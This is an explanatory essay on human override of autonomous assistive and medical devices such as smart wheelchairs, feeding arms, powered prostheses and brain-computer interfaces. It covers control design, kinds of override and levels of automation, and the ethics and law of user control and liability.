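# Human override of autonomous assistive and medical devices

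## Assistive devices that act for their users, and what it means to override one

Assistive devices help people do daily tasks that their bodies cannot do alone. A powered wheelchair helps with moving around, a robotic arm helps with reaching, and a prosthetic leg replaces a missing one. Medical devices such as surgical robots and implants act on the body itself. Most wheelchairs and robotic arms only follow commands, so when the user pushes the joystick forward, the wheelchair rolls forward. A growing number of devices also have software that estimates what the user probably wants and then does some or all of it. Human override lets a person overrule that software by cancelling what the device is doing or replacing it with another action. An override works only if it reaches the controller, which turns sensor readings and user commands into movement, stimulation or a dose.

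### The devices

The powered wheelchair is the most common of these machines. *Turning Assistive Machines into Assistive Robots* (Argall, 2015) describes research wheelchairs that avoid collisions, help their users through doorways, dock automatically, or follow a wall or a person. Argall cites an estimate that 1.4 to 2.1 million people would benefit from such a "smart" wheelchair at least some of the time.

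With a robot arm bolted to the wheelchair, the user can also pick up a cup or open a door. *Point and Go* (2025), a paper on steering such arms, reports that over 9 million people in the United States have a disability affecting self-care, and cites the Manus and the Jaco as examples of arms that could help them.

Tucker, Olivier and colleagues (2015), in *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics*, reserve "prosthesis" for a device that replaces a missing limb, "orthosis" for one that assists an impaired limb, and "exoskeleton" for one that strengthens a healthy person. Many other writers call any powered frame that a person wears an exoskeleton. For override, a more useful distinction is whether the device can generate force on its own. Active legs can and semi-active ones cannot, according to *Active lower limb prosthetics*, a review of design problems in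 artificial legs. A semi-active knee can hurt its user by giving way, and an active knee can also hurt them by moving the leg forcefully.

A brain-controlled hand is a motorised glove or artificial hand that closes when software finds signs of an intended grasp in the brain's electrical activity. An implanted defibrillator delivers a shock when it detects a dangerous heart rhythm, and some implanted brain stimulators run in a closed loop, meaning that they measure the effect of their pulses and adjust them without instruction from anyone. With a surgical robot, the surgeon has the controls and can override it, while the patient it could injure is usually unconscious.

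### Why designers give them autonomy

The main reason is that a robot arm needs more inputs than a two-axis joystick supplies. The joystick is enough for a wheelchair, which needs only a heading and a speed. In *Learning and designing shared control skills from demonstrations for assistive robots*, a doctoral thesis built around a wheelchair-and-arm robot at the German Aerospace Center, Quere (2024) counts at least six inputs for the position and orientation of the robot's hand, plus one for the gripper.

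The standard workaround is mode switching, in which the joystick controls two movements at a time and a button changes which two. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (2025), participants used a two-axis joystick to control seven movements through four modes: sideways and forwards, height and wrist rotation, wrist orientation, and opening or closing the gripper. Mode switching works, but Quere objects that it breaks the flow of motion and makes a task like opening a door and driving through it extremely hard.

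Control is even harder for people who cannot use a joystick. They may have a sip-and-puff switch, which they work by sucking and blowing on a straw, or a headrest with proximity sensors. According to Argall, these generally carry one dimension of command at a time, occasionally two, and the size of the command is preset, so a harder puff does not make the wheelchair go faster. Controlling an arm with seven movements one dimension at a time requires seven modes. Both Argall and Quere call it a paradox that the more severe someone's impairment is, the more they could gain from a complicated machine and the harder it is for them to operate.

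Autonomy gets around the problem by having the device do more in response to each command. In *A Comparison of Myoelectric Control Modes for an Assistive Robotic Virtual Platform* (2024), users controlled a simulated arm with muscle signals. The manual mode gave them eight actions to choose from (both directions on three axes, plus open and close), and automatic grasping cut that to six. In the fully automatic mode, the user picked an object and a destination and the arm did everything else. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026) describes a similar range for a robot controlled by eye movements and EEG (recordings of brain activity from the scalp). At the lowest level, the user navigates by eye and orders each action separately. At the middle level, the user looks at a landmark and the robot drives there by itself. At the highest level, the user conveys only a choice,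 such as which drink, and the robot handles the driving and the fetching.

Each step up in autonomy adds convenience but also uncertainty, because one command sets off a long series of movements, and any of them can go wrong even if the command was right. Users seem to sense this. Argall reports that they overwhelmingly prefer to give up as little control as possible. Quere wants users to keep the decisions that matter to them. When the robot pours a drink, for example, it holds the bottle over the mug while the user controls the tilt, and therefore how much comes out.

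Autonomy is attractive to users who can give a device only limited input, but they also have to use that input to override it. Cancelling a movement takes a single yes-or-no signal, so someone with one switch can cancel what a robotic arm is doing. Steering the arm somewhere better is harder because it takes a continuous stream of commands in seven dimensions.

### The layers of control

Engineers usually build these controllers in layers. In the scheme that Tucker and colleagues propose for powered legs, the high level estimates what the user is trying to do, the mid level converts that into a target for the device, and the low level drives the motors until the device matches the target.

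Take a man with a powered prosthetic leg who is walking towards a flight of stairs. The high level has to settle which activity he is engaged in: standing, walking on the flat, going down stairs. This is where the classifier sits, the software that sorts signals into categories on which the rest of the controller then acts. Its raw material, according to *A Survey of Teleceptive Sensing for Wearable Assistive Robotic Devices* (2019), typically comes from motion and force sensors in the prosthesis and from the electrical activity of muscles in the remaining part of the leg. Researchers have proposed adding sensors that look ahead at the terrain. ("Teleceptive" means sensing at a distance, as a camera does.)

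Once the classifier has produced a label, the mid level determines where the leg is in its stride and what the joints should do next. *Environment Classification for Robotic Leg Prostheses and Exoskeletons* (2022) reports that most designs use a separate small program for each activity, which steps through the phases of the stride using stiffness and damping values that engineers have tuned by hand. The low level then measures the difference between the joint's actual and intended positions and sends current to the motor to correct it.

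A fault has a different effect in each layer. If the motor lags, the toe scuffs the floor. If the mid level gets the phase wrong and treats the foot as still in the air after it has landed, the knee stays loose and buckles under the man's weight. If the classifier mistakes stairs for level ground, the leg steps over the edge even though every layer below the classifier works correctly. The survey of teleceptive sensing notes that high-level errors propagate down through the layers, with possible results including drops, spills, trips and falls.

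The classifier's errors are hard to override partly because they do not look like malfunctions. A shuddering motor is easy to notice, but a leg or an arm that smoothly makes the wrong movement gives its user no jolt or noise to react to. Cutting power to the motors also acts only on the lowest layer of control and leaves the classifier's label unchanged, so when the power returns, the device may resume the activity its user just tried to end.

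The classifier has even less information to work with for arms and hands. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes muscle and brain signals as noisy, low in bandwidth, and highly variable both between people and within the same person. It also notes that designers typically let the device contribute more as its confidence in its estimate rises. This is sensible on average, but it means that the device acts most strongly on the mistakes it is most confident about.

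Many assistive devices take commands from their users instead of guessing what they intend to do. *Review of control strategies for lower-limb exoskeletons to assist gait* (2021) found that only about 20% of the controllers it covered included high-level control, which determines the user's activity, partly because the activity rarely changes in a laboratory. The most common method was recognising the user's movement, used by 27 controllers, while 15 relied on manual input and 13 detected the terrain. Most commercial exoskeletons that do all the walking for their wearer still relied on direct input from the user. A wearer who has just pressed "stand up" knows what is about to happen, and automatic recognition takes away that knowledge, which is very useful in an override.

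### What counts as an override

An override is an act by a person that replaces or cancels what the device is doing or about to do, and that the device must obey. When a sensor halts a wheelchair in front of a wall, that is a protective function of the machine rather than an override, because no person acted. In many designs, the controller averages the user's joystick command with a command of its own (blending). Pushing the joystick then influences the movement but is not an override, because the controller can outweigh it.

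Several other arrangements go by the same name or do a similar job, and a single hypothetical case helps to compare them. A woman who cannot move her arms is eating soup using a robot arm on her wheelchair. She has a switch beside her head and a small joystick under her chin. The arm has filled the spoon and brought it within a hand's width of her lips when she starts to cough.

Suppose she hits the switch and the arm freezes. This kind of override, called a stop, ends the action without starting another. It does what she asked, but it leaves a spoonful of hot soup in front of her face while her head jerks back and forth. Deciding what the arm should do next is a separate design problem.

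A veto cancels one action and leaves the device running. If the switch means "not this spoonful", the arm returns the spoon to the bowl and waits, ready for the next one. This fits her situation best, since she still wants lunch.

Under an approval design, the arm would have stopped a hand's width away anyway and stayed there until she said yes. A cough would then do no harm, because the spoon would not come closer without her approval. Strictly speaking, withholding approval is not an override, because the last stretch of movement has not begun and she has nothing to cancel. The design also requires her to approve every spoonful, and it depends on what the designer accepts as approval. An open mouth is an obvious signal for a feeding robot, but people also open their mouths when they cough, so a cough could register as a yes.

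In a takeover, she steers the spoon aside herself with the chin joystick. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces this idea to what engineers in the 1970s called traded control, in which human and machine alternate periods of control, and contrasts it with shared control, in which both act on the task together. A takeover is an unscheduled trade of control. It is also the most demanding kind of override, because it requires fine steering when her chin is least steady.

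She might also push the spoon away with her face. If the motors keep pressing towards her mouth and the spoon swings back as soon as she lets up, she has overpowered the feeding arm for a moment, but it has not responded to a command. A designer can make the same push a real override by programming the arm to retreat when it detects an unexpected force. Her gesture looks the same in both cases, and only the controller differs. The wearer of a strong exoskeleton may not be able to overpower it, and an implant has no moving part that the user can push away.

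Lastly, she might have set the arm to manual that morning because she had a cold. Turning autonomy off in advance is a setting. It prevents the unwanted spoonful, but she has to steer all the others herself, and it doesn't help someone who did not expect to cough.

A manufacturer could describe any of these six arrangements with the words "the user stays in control", which is a good reason to keep the terms separate. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026), a review of robots in clinical care, similarly argues that a single autonomy label hides important differences. It calls for reports on clinical robots to specify, among other things, who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions, who can override the system and who remains accountable.

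### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed the best-known scale of how much control a machine leaves to a person. The ten-level scale appeared in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles and their manipulators. *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book by Sheridan, explains that the scale was a reply to the popular notion that a system is either automated or it isn't.

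*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reprints the wording that became standard after a revision in 2000, and the table below paraphrases it. The feeding-arm column is an illustration.

| Level | What the computer does | The feeding arm at this level | What it leaves the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | She steers every spoonful | Everything |
| 2 | Offers all the options | A screen lists everything on the table | The choice and the action |
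| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows soup, bread and water | The choice and the action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen suggests soup | The choice and the action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The spoon comes after she says yes | An approval |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | A tone sounds, and three seconds later the spoon comes | A veto with a time limit |
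| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The spoon comes, and the screen records it | A report afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The spoon comes, and she can look up the record | A report on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | The spoon comes, and the screen may or may not mention it | Perhaps a report |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The arm feeds her on its own schedule | Nothing |

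At level 5 a device acts only if the user approves, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the user objects, so the two levels differ when the user doesn't answer. If a woman is having a coughing fit and gives no answer, a feeding arm at level 5 stays where it is, but one at level 6 pushes a spoon into her mouth.

*Plan or not* (2014) tested almost exactly this contrast in an experiment on urban search and rescue. Participants saw the building only through the robot's cameras. Each time the robot finished an action, it beeped and gave its human partner ten seconds to respond. One version of the robot had a planner and took the next step of its plan if the time ran out, so the person had a veto with a time limit. The other version had no plan and kept waiting, which amounted to an approval design in which the person also had to come up with the action. In both versions, the person could pick any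 action the robot could perform at that point.

A ten-second pause gives the user ample time to intervene, but it slows the meal. A bowl of soup might take thirty spoonfuls, so pausing before each one would add five minutes. A prosthetic leg cannot pause like this in mid-stride.

The table's scale is misleading for physical devices from level 7 upwards, where it suggests that the person gets a report at best, because it treats an action as instantaneous. An arm carrying a spoon takes a few seconds to move, so even if it starts without asking, it can have a switch that lets the person stop it partway. A defibrillator's shock is over before anyone could interrupt it. The level therefore describes what happens by default, and whether a person can interrupt an action already under way is a separate question for each device.

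*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* also criticises the scale, calling it "mind-limiting" because a single line from human control to computer autonomy implies that more automation always means less human control. The paper argues for designs with high levels of both. It mentions a refinement from 2000 that splits a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out), each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. Other critics complained that the scale gave no guidance on design. Sheridan replied in a later book that the original report was never meant to give any.

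The critics are mostly right about the soup. If the arm had a camera and held the spoon back when it detected coughing, it would be more automatic and the woman would lose nothing. The stages also help, because the arm can locate her mouth without asking anyone and still need her yes before moving the spoon the last hand's width. But some steps up the scale do trade the user's control for automation. Moving an arm from level 6 to level 7 without adding a way to interrupt it replaces the user's veto with a notification.

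### What makes an override effective

An override is effective if the user can notice the need for it, decide to use it and signal that decision, and if the device then obeys in time, with a safe result. A device can fail any of these conditions even if its manual describes an override, so a switch that the controller obeys is only part of what the user needs.

Users must notice what a device is doing before they can decide to override it. Suppose a closed-loop brain stimulator raises its output a little over several nights. The patient feels irritable and attributes this to a bad week. The patient has a handheld remote with a working off button but no reason to press it. Devices at levels 8 and 9 are prone to this kind of failure because they need not notify their users of what they have done.

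A smart wheelchair slows and swings left, away from where its user was heading. It may have detected a drop at the kerb, or it may have picked the wrong doorway. The user could take control back at once with the joystick, but hesitates because that would be dangerous if there is a drop. Operators of automated industrial plants face a similar problem. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process control, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a plant can expand the human operator's problems rather than eliminate them, and examined the usual practice of leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. A 1999 experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, supports part of this concern. People recovered less well from automation failures when the automation had relieved them of carrying out the task. The experiment used a computer-based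 control task, which is quite different from steering a wheelchair on a pavement, but a wheelchair user who has not been steering plausibly also has less sense of what the machine is doing.

A narrow input channel makes it harder for a user to signal an override. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2019) describes a web interface through which people with profound motor impairments operated a mobile robot with a cursor and a single button. The interface had separate modes for looking around, raising the robot's spine, driving, and moving or turning a hand, so the effect of a click depended on the mode. The paper warns of mode errors, in which the right command in the wrong mode produces the wrong result. For example, a user who sees the robot's hand heading for a glass might click to pull it back while the interface is still in driving mode, and the whole robot would move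 instead. The designers gave each mode a distinct appearance to make such errors less likely, which helps if the user has time to look.

The device also has to obey an override soon enough for it to help. An exoskeleton's software might act on a stop command only between steps, because halting halfway through a step could topple the wearer. If her crutch slips just after the leg has started to swing and she presses stop, the exoskeleton registers the command but finishes the step, and she falls before it stops.

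The last condition is that the override must leave the user safe. Suppose a man going down stairs on a powered prosthetic leg feels it begin the wrong movement. He knows what is wrong and presses the cut-off on his belt, and the motor stops immediately. Each of these steps works as it should, but without the motor the knee goes slack under his weight and he falls.

An override needs all five conditions, so small weaknesses add up. If each condition held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Real failures are unlikely to be independent. The cough that makes the woman need an override also shakes her head away from the switch, spoils her aim with the joystick and leaves her little attention for choosing between them.

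An override that fails only occasionally is easy to miss in testing. Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers on shared control and shared autonomy from 2020 to 2024, with assistive robotics as the largest field of application. Forty-one had fewer than two participants, usually because they had no user study or only an informal demonstration by the authors. Among the studies with more than two, the median was ten. If an override fails one time in twenty and ten people each try it once, there is about a 60% chance that none of them sees it fail.

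## The argument for a user's right to override, and the objections to it

An override takes work to build and can make a device less safe, so designers need a reason to provide one. A common reason is that users have a right to it. The argument for that right has four premises:

1. Authority: people have authority over their own bodies and movements.
2. Misreading: a device will sometimes misread its user or the scene around it.
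3. Knowledge: the user often knows something that the device cannot sense, such as pain or a change of mind.
4. Acceptable risk: an override lets the user act on that knowledge without creating too much danger.

If all four premises are true, a device that moves or treats a person's body should obey that person's override. The premise about authority is a moral claim and would hold even if devices never made mistakes. The premises about misreading and knowledge are factual and could weaken as devices improve. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on how engineers have built the override, so a user could have a right to a stop button on one device but not on another.

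### Authority over one's own body

Medical law already gives patients something close to the authority that this argument claims for device users. Kiener and Douglas, in *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, describe consent as a process that continues throughout treatment. They cite the 1993 Canadian case *Ciarlariello v Schacter* for the patient's right to stop a procedure that is already under way. A user who agreed to an implant last year can therefore still object to what it does today, which answers the objection that users give up their authority when they accept a device.

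A robotic arm bolted to a wheelchair is not obviously part of anyone's body, though. In *Doing Things with Thoughts*, Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues (2018) discuss a version of this problem in criminal law, involving brain–computer interfaces (BCIs), which turn brain signals into commands for a machine. The US Model Penal Code defines an act as a bodily movement, so on a literal reading, a paralysed person who hit someone with a BCI-controlled robot would not have acted. They suggest treating artificial limbs as "quasi-bodily", because these serve the same function as natural limbs and their users may regard them as their own. They would not extend this to machines away from the body.

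By that standard, the authority premise covers a prosthetic leg, because it is part of its user's body, and a feeding arm, because it puts a spoon in its user's mouth. A robot that fetches a drink from the kitchen doesn't touch anyone, so its user's claim to override it is more like an owner's claim over a dishwasher.

Another objection is that users would gladly hand over control. Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, point out that someone in a brain-controlled wheelchair may not care which path it takes across a room, and that letting the wheelchair steer may even increase their overall autonomy. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, similarly argues that people can delegate lower levels of autonomy to a device without threatening their moral autonomy. Both are probably right, but people who delegate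 a task can keep the power to take it back, just as taxi passengers who let the driver choose the route can still ask to get out.

### What users want

The evidence on how much control users want is limited and mixed. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction* (2012), by Kim and colleagues, reports a pilot study in which ten people with spinal cord injuries used a wheelchair-mounted robotic arm to pick things up and put them down. According to the Assistive Robotics Lab at UCF, which ran the study, participants used either a manual mode or a supervised autonomous one during three weeks of training and testing.

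*Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* (Kronhardt, Pascher and Gerken, 2023) summarizes a study by Kim and colleagues of ten people in two groups. Autonomy reduced the effort of the tasks, but satisfaction did not differ significantly between the modes. Kim and colleagues suggested that people experience an autonomous robot as one more outside agent to depend on. This may be true, but such a small study could easily miss a real difference in satisfaction. It gives designers little more than a reason to doubt that saving effort is enough to please users.

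Kronhardt and colleagues also report a study by Pollak and colleagues in which people showed significantly fewer stress symptoms when they controlled a robotic arm manually than when it acted autonomously. But in interviews by Herlant and colleagues, three people who used a manually controlled Jaco arm every day said they had given up on using it for basic tasks such as eating, because they had to switch modes so often, and relied on carers instead. None of this research compared an autonomous arm that had a good override with one that had none, which would be the most relevant comparison here.

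Some users of neural devices have described feeling more in control, and others less. Kiener and Douglas quote one who said, "I could push on or off and do what I wanted to do." Richter quotes another, who had deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, as saying, "I feel like a robot." Philosophers chose these remarks to illustrate arguments, so the remarks are not evidence of how common either experience is.

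Nancy Smith's case is harder to classify. A car crash in 2008 left Smith, who had enjoyed playing the piano, paralysed from the neck down. In a clinical trial years later, she played simple melodies by imagining an on-screen keyboard while an implant recorded her brain activity. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* (2025) reports that, to Smith, the piano seemed to play itself. Richard Andersen, who led the trial, said the system could detect her intention hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to play.

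The device seems to have read Smith's intentions correctly, since the tunes were the ones she meant to play. But she lacked the experience of starting each note. Researchers have measured this experience, called the sense of agency, in experiments on shared control. A veto would not have supplied it, and would have been hard to use because the note came before she knew she was playing it. An early note in "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" is merely odd, but a robotic hand that closed equally early around someone's wrist would be a serious problem.

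Matt Angle, the chief executive of the brain-computer interface company Paradromics, told Scientific American that AI lets users choose how much agency to give up for speed. Angle wondered whether people who hand over control will find the resulting actions alien or will come to feel that they wanted them all along. If they come to feel that way, users could lose control and still be satisfied, so designers could not infer from a lack of complaints that nobody needs an override.

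### Devices that misread their users

In *When Thinking is Doing*, Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu (2020) imagine a man called Bob whose robotic arm moves when he vividly pictures a movement. During an argument, the arm punches someone, and Bob says he never intended it. He might have pictured the punch involuntarily, or the software might have misclassified another brain signal as the command.

Better software would reduce these errors and, one could argue, eventually make overrides unnecessary. Rainey and colleagues doubt that it can remove the errors altogether, because nobody can identify what in the brain marks the moment a plan becomes an action. A person can intend to make coffee the whole time they are reading a newspaper, so even a device that detected this intention perfectly could not determine when to start the coffee.

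Even a very accurate device makes mistakes that its user may want to override. If an assistive arm makes 300 movements a day and 99% of them are what its user wanted, it still makes three unwanted movements a day.

A device might also catch some of its own mistakes. Scientific American reports that researchers at Synchron, a BCI company, have found in unpublished work that they can detect an error signal in the brain just before a user selects the wrong option on a screen. The device could use this signal to correct the choice before the user was aware of the mistake. But the correction is a guess about what the user wants, and Synchron's chief executive, Tom Oxley, acknowledged that it would mean acting on the user's behalf. Error detection makes wrong actions rarer, but the user may need to cancel some of the corrections.

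### What the user knows and the device does not

Radiotherapy accidents in the 1980s illustrate the knowledge premise, because the patients had crucial information that the machine's operators lacked. The Therac-25, a computerised machine for treating cancer, gave patients massive overdoses of radiation while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. According to Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, the technicians could tell that something was wrong only from patients who reported pain.

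At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the automatic system had better information than the operators. Elish notes that it received a reading of the water level in the steam generator, whereas the operators had to infer the level from a different tank. When a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, backup pumps started automatically. The operators, misled by their instruments, thought there was too much water and shut the pumps off, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

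The two accidents do not contradict each other, because the missing facts were of different kinds. People generally know better than a machine can detect whether they are in pain or have changed their minds. The machine may have better information about a water level, or about a kerb behind the user's wheelchair. The knowledge premise therefore strongly supports overriding a device because it hurts or because its user no longer wants what it is doing. Its support for overriding a device's readings of its surroundings is weaker, especially if the user cannot see what the sensors detect.

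An implant can make it harder for users to know their own wishes. Kiener and Douglas imagine Victor, a pianist with bipolar disorder, whose mood-stabilising implant also dulls his passion for music. When the implant later begins to impair his dexterity, he keeps it because he no longer cares about playing. Victor understands the facts and passes the usual tests of mental capacity, but the device has altered the values he would use to decide whether to override it. Kiener and Douglas think his doctors should look into how he came to hold those values before accepting his continued consent. Such an inquiry is sensible for a decision about months of treatment, but the need for one would be a bad reason to ignore Victor if he pressed a stop button.

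### Whether people can override safely

Giving a person control at a bad moment can be worse than leaving the machine in control. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the aircraft's computers passed primary control to the pilots. The plane then stalled. To recover, the pilots needed to lower the nose, but one of them kept pulling it up. The plane crashed four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Elish cites decades of research showing that people are bad at taking over at the last minute in an emergency.

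This is a strong objection to takeovers but a weaker one to vetoes, since a user needs no piloting skill to cancel a spoonful of soup. But the safety of a veto depends on what the device does next, and a prosthetic knee that goes slack on the stairs is dangerous. The acceptable-risk premise therefore holds for only some overrides, though engineers can make it hold more often by designing better ones.

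### The proposal to put a veto in every semi-autonomous system

The best-known call for a user override is *Help, hope, and hype*, a 2017 *Science* article about brain-controlled prostheses. Clausen, Fetz and six colleagues were concerned that when a brain controls a semi-autonomous robot, it becomes difficult to identify the source of an act. They proposed that any semi-autonomous system should include some form of veto, such as an override by voluntary eye movements.

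They qualified this by saying that whether a system is safe, ethical and legal to use depends on how reliable the veto signal is and on when a veto can reduce the risk. Because devices are right most of the time, even a low rate of false vetoes can cancel more right movements than wrong ones. Suppose again that an arm makes 300 movements a day, three of them wrong. If its veto detector catches 90% of the wrong movements but also misfires on 5% of the right ones, it will cancel about three wrong movements and fifteen right ones every day. About five out of six cancellations would be unwanted, and the user might well switch the detector off.

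Clausen and colleagues also considered who should be responsible for injuries. They wrote that a person who failed to use a veto could be liable, just as a driver may be responsible for failing to brake. Using an unpredictable robot for a risky task, such as picking up a baby, might count as negligence. Manufacturers have their own responsibilities for design, manufacture and marketing, including disclosing risks.

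A BCI user may still be responsible for an injury even if they could not control the device when it happened. Clausen and colleagues compare such a user to a driver who knowingly fails to take antiseizure medication properly and then injures someone during a seizure. The driver is responsible because of the earlier choice, and the BCI user could be too if the harm was reasonably foreseeable and the user had cognitive control over the risky choices that led to it.

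To help courts tell malfunction from misuse, they suggested a device that continuously records all the relevant system parameters. They noted that continuous surveillance invades privacy and is arguably discriminatory, because nobody collects such data on people who do not use BCIs. The recording could show that no veto arrived, but it might not show whether the user had noticed anything to veto.

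### What others have written since

Steinert and colleagues endorsed the veto and called on engineers to provide ways of stopping a device, ideally at any time and through an output channel other than the BCI. They distinguished the veto from executory control, which is the power to start a movement, and guidance control, which is the power to shape it along the way. In their view, a movement can be a person's own action if the person has either executory or guidance control, but the ability to stop it is not enough on its own.

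The comparison with a driver is weaker for a BCI user whose only power is a veto, because a driver who fails to brake was already driving, whereas this user neither started the movement nor steered it. Steinert and colleagues note that the law might still hold such a user responsible for an omission if they could have stopped the movement. But blaming someone for failing to stop a movement is different from blaming them for making it, and depends much more on whether they really could have stopped it.

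Maslen and Rainey applied the idea to devices that turn imagined speech into a synthetic voice. They argue that a "no-go" command becomes more valuable as more of the process is automated. With predictive text, people can read and correct a message before they send it. Continuous speech has no drafting stage, so a speaker can stop mid-sentence, but listeners will already have heard the beginning. Asking the user for a signal before each phrase would help, but the review *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (2024) warns that these signals may conflict with the speed and continuity of speech.

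Some later writing on liability has been harder on users than Clausen and colleagues were. According to a summary by the research project INTERFACES, a 2018 paper by Bublitz and colleagues, *Legal liabilities of BCI-users*, concluded that users will usually be responsible even if a computer controls the harmful event. Using a machine that might foreseeably do unforeseeable things is enough for negligence or recklessness. In tort law, which covers compensation for harm, the paper favours strict liability, under which a person pays whether or not they were at fault. But Bublitz and colleagues suggested reconsidering negligence liability when a BCI restores a lost ability. A 2024 review, *Understanding the Ethical Issues of Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, lists failing to prevent a harmful effect among the grounds for liability that Bublitz and colleagues identified.

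Rainey and colleagues explain why responsibility is hard to assign here. A user with limited control over a device seems less responsible for what it does, but using it despite knowing about that limit seems to make the user more responsible, perhaps even reckless. They would treat it as a mitigating factor if the person needed the device rather than using it for recreation. This seems right, since a hobbyist can stop flying a brain-controlled drone, but a paralysed woman cannot reasonably stop eating because her feeding arm sometimes makes errors.

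### Whether a veto protects users or gets them blamed

Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her correctly, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver at the wheel could have braked but was looking down. Within days, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver.

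A veto could expose users of assistive devices to the same blame as pilots. Elish explains that, under certification standards, an aircraft autopilot counts as working correctly as long as the pilot gets the specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the failure can only be attributed to human error. The maker of a robotic arm could similarly argue that the arm met its specification and the user had a stop switch. Users could also be worse off than pilots or test drivers, because they may be the ones the device injures and they are less free to stop supervising it.

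*Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, a 2017 review, cites a survey by Nijboer and colleagues in which most brain-computer interface (BCI) researchers agreed that users are responsible for the actions they carry out through a BCI. The review also describes the opposite view, that an unintended action is a flaw in the device. *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces* raises the concern that people who depend on BCIs may end up deserving more blame and punishment than others because of factors they cannot control.

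Blame for the Therac-25 accidents fell on the manufacturer rather than the operators. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault, and partly because the technicians had no way to see the malfunction. The second reason suggests a fair rule for vetoes: a user should be liable for failing to veto only if the override was effective for that person at that moment, meaning they could have noticed the error and used the override to reach a safe result. The manufacturer should have to prove that the override was effective, since it designed the device and is likely to understand the records better than the user does.

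Leaving out the veto would not protect users from blame either. Under the approach of Bublitz and colleagues, users can be liable just for using an unpredictable machine. Without a veto, they would keep that liability and lose their chance to prevent the harm. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025), a paper about AI avatars that act on a person's behalf, argues instead that people are morally responsible for what their avatars do only if they can intervene. On that theory, leaving out the veto might protect users from blame. Still, it would be better to keep the veto and limit the liability. A legal duty for BCI developers to act in their users' best interests, as doctors must for patients, would help. Scientific American reports that Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, and colleagues have proposed such a duty.

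### Hard cases

A user with dementia drives her wheelchair toward a stairwell. The wheelchair detects the drop and stops, and she pushes the joystick forward. This case challenges the knowledge premise, because the wheelchair has detected the stairs, while she may not have noticed them or may not understand the danger. She has no right to make it go forward. But she still knows things the wheelchair cannot sense, such as that she is frightened or does not want to go to the dining room, so it should stop when she tells it to. She keeps the right to stop the wheelchair and to steer it anywhere that is not dangerous.

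Designers can prevent all users from driving a wheelchair down a staircase, since hardly anyone wants to, and then the wheelchair does not need to identify who has dementia. But if the sensor wrongly registers a dark carpet as a drop, a user who can see the carpet needs some way to override the stop, perhaps at very low speed. If the user cannot judge whether it is safe to continue, a carer may have to override it instead.

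Blaming her for failing to stop would make little sense. According to *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (2025), the law can exempt people with limited cognitive capacities from liability and usually holds someone else liable for the harm they cause. That person has a reason to want an override too, which creates further problems.

If a user has a seizure, his hand may jerk the joystick and swing his wheelchair towards a wall. This movement isn't an override, because an override is an act by a person and the movement isn't an act. As Steinert and colleagues note, the Model Penal Code excludes convulsions from voluntary acts. The user's authority is intact, but the acceptable-risk premise fails while the seizure lasts, because obeying his signals would be dangerous and would not carry out his wishes. The wheelchair may therefore ignore the steering. If it can't detect whether he also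 meant to stop, slowing to a halt usually does less harm if it is the wrong choice, but this doesn't hold on a level crossing.

Kiener and Douglas imagine an implant called NeuroGuard that predicts seizures and prevents them with electrical pulses. It notifies its user, Maria, through an app so that she can veto each intervention. She can exercise this right only between the warning and the start of the seizure, because after that she may be unable to decide anything.

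The authority premise and the acceptable-risk premise conflict when a user wants to harm himself. If he has authority over his own body, it is unclear why anyone else should decide which risks to it are acceptable. *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions* applies this reasoning to assisted suicide by completely paralysed patients, arguing that if BCI users are liable for harming others, they should also be able to take responsibility for acts against themselves.

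That argument supports the view that an act performed through a device can be the user's own, but it doesn't follow that the device must perform it. Patients can refuse a treatment without being entitled to demand any treatment they like, and the same distinction applies to devices. Users who have the capacity to make the decision keep the right to stop a device from acting on them, but they are not entitled to use an override to make a robotic arm injure them.

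Stopping an implant can be dangerous if the patient depends on it, and an implant that affects mood may itself have produced the wish to stop. For such cases, Kiener and Douglas suggest holding several discussions over time, or weakening or pausing the implant while the patient decides. If a pause is medically safe, doctors could pause the implant as soon as the patient asks to stop it and leave the permanent decision until later.

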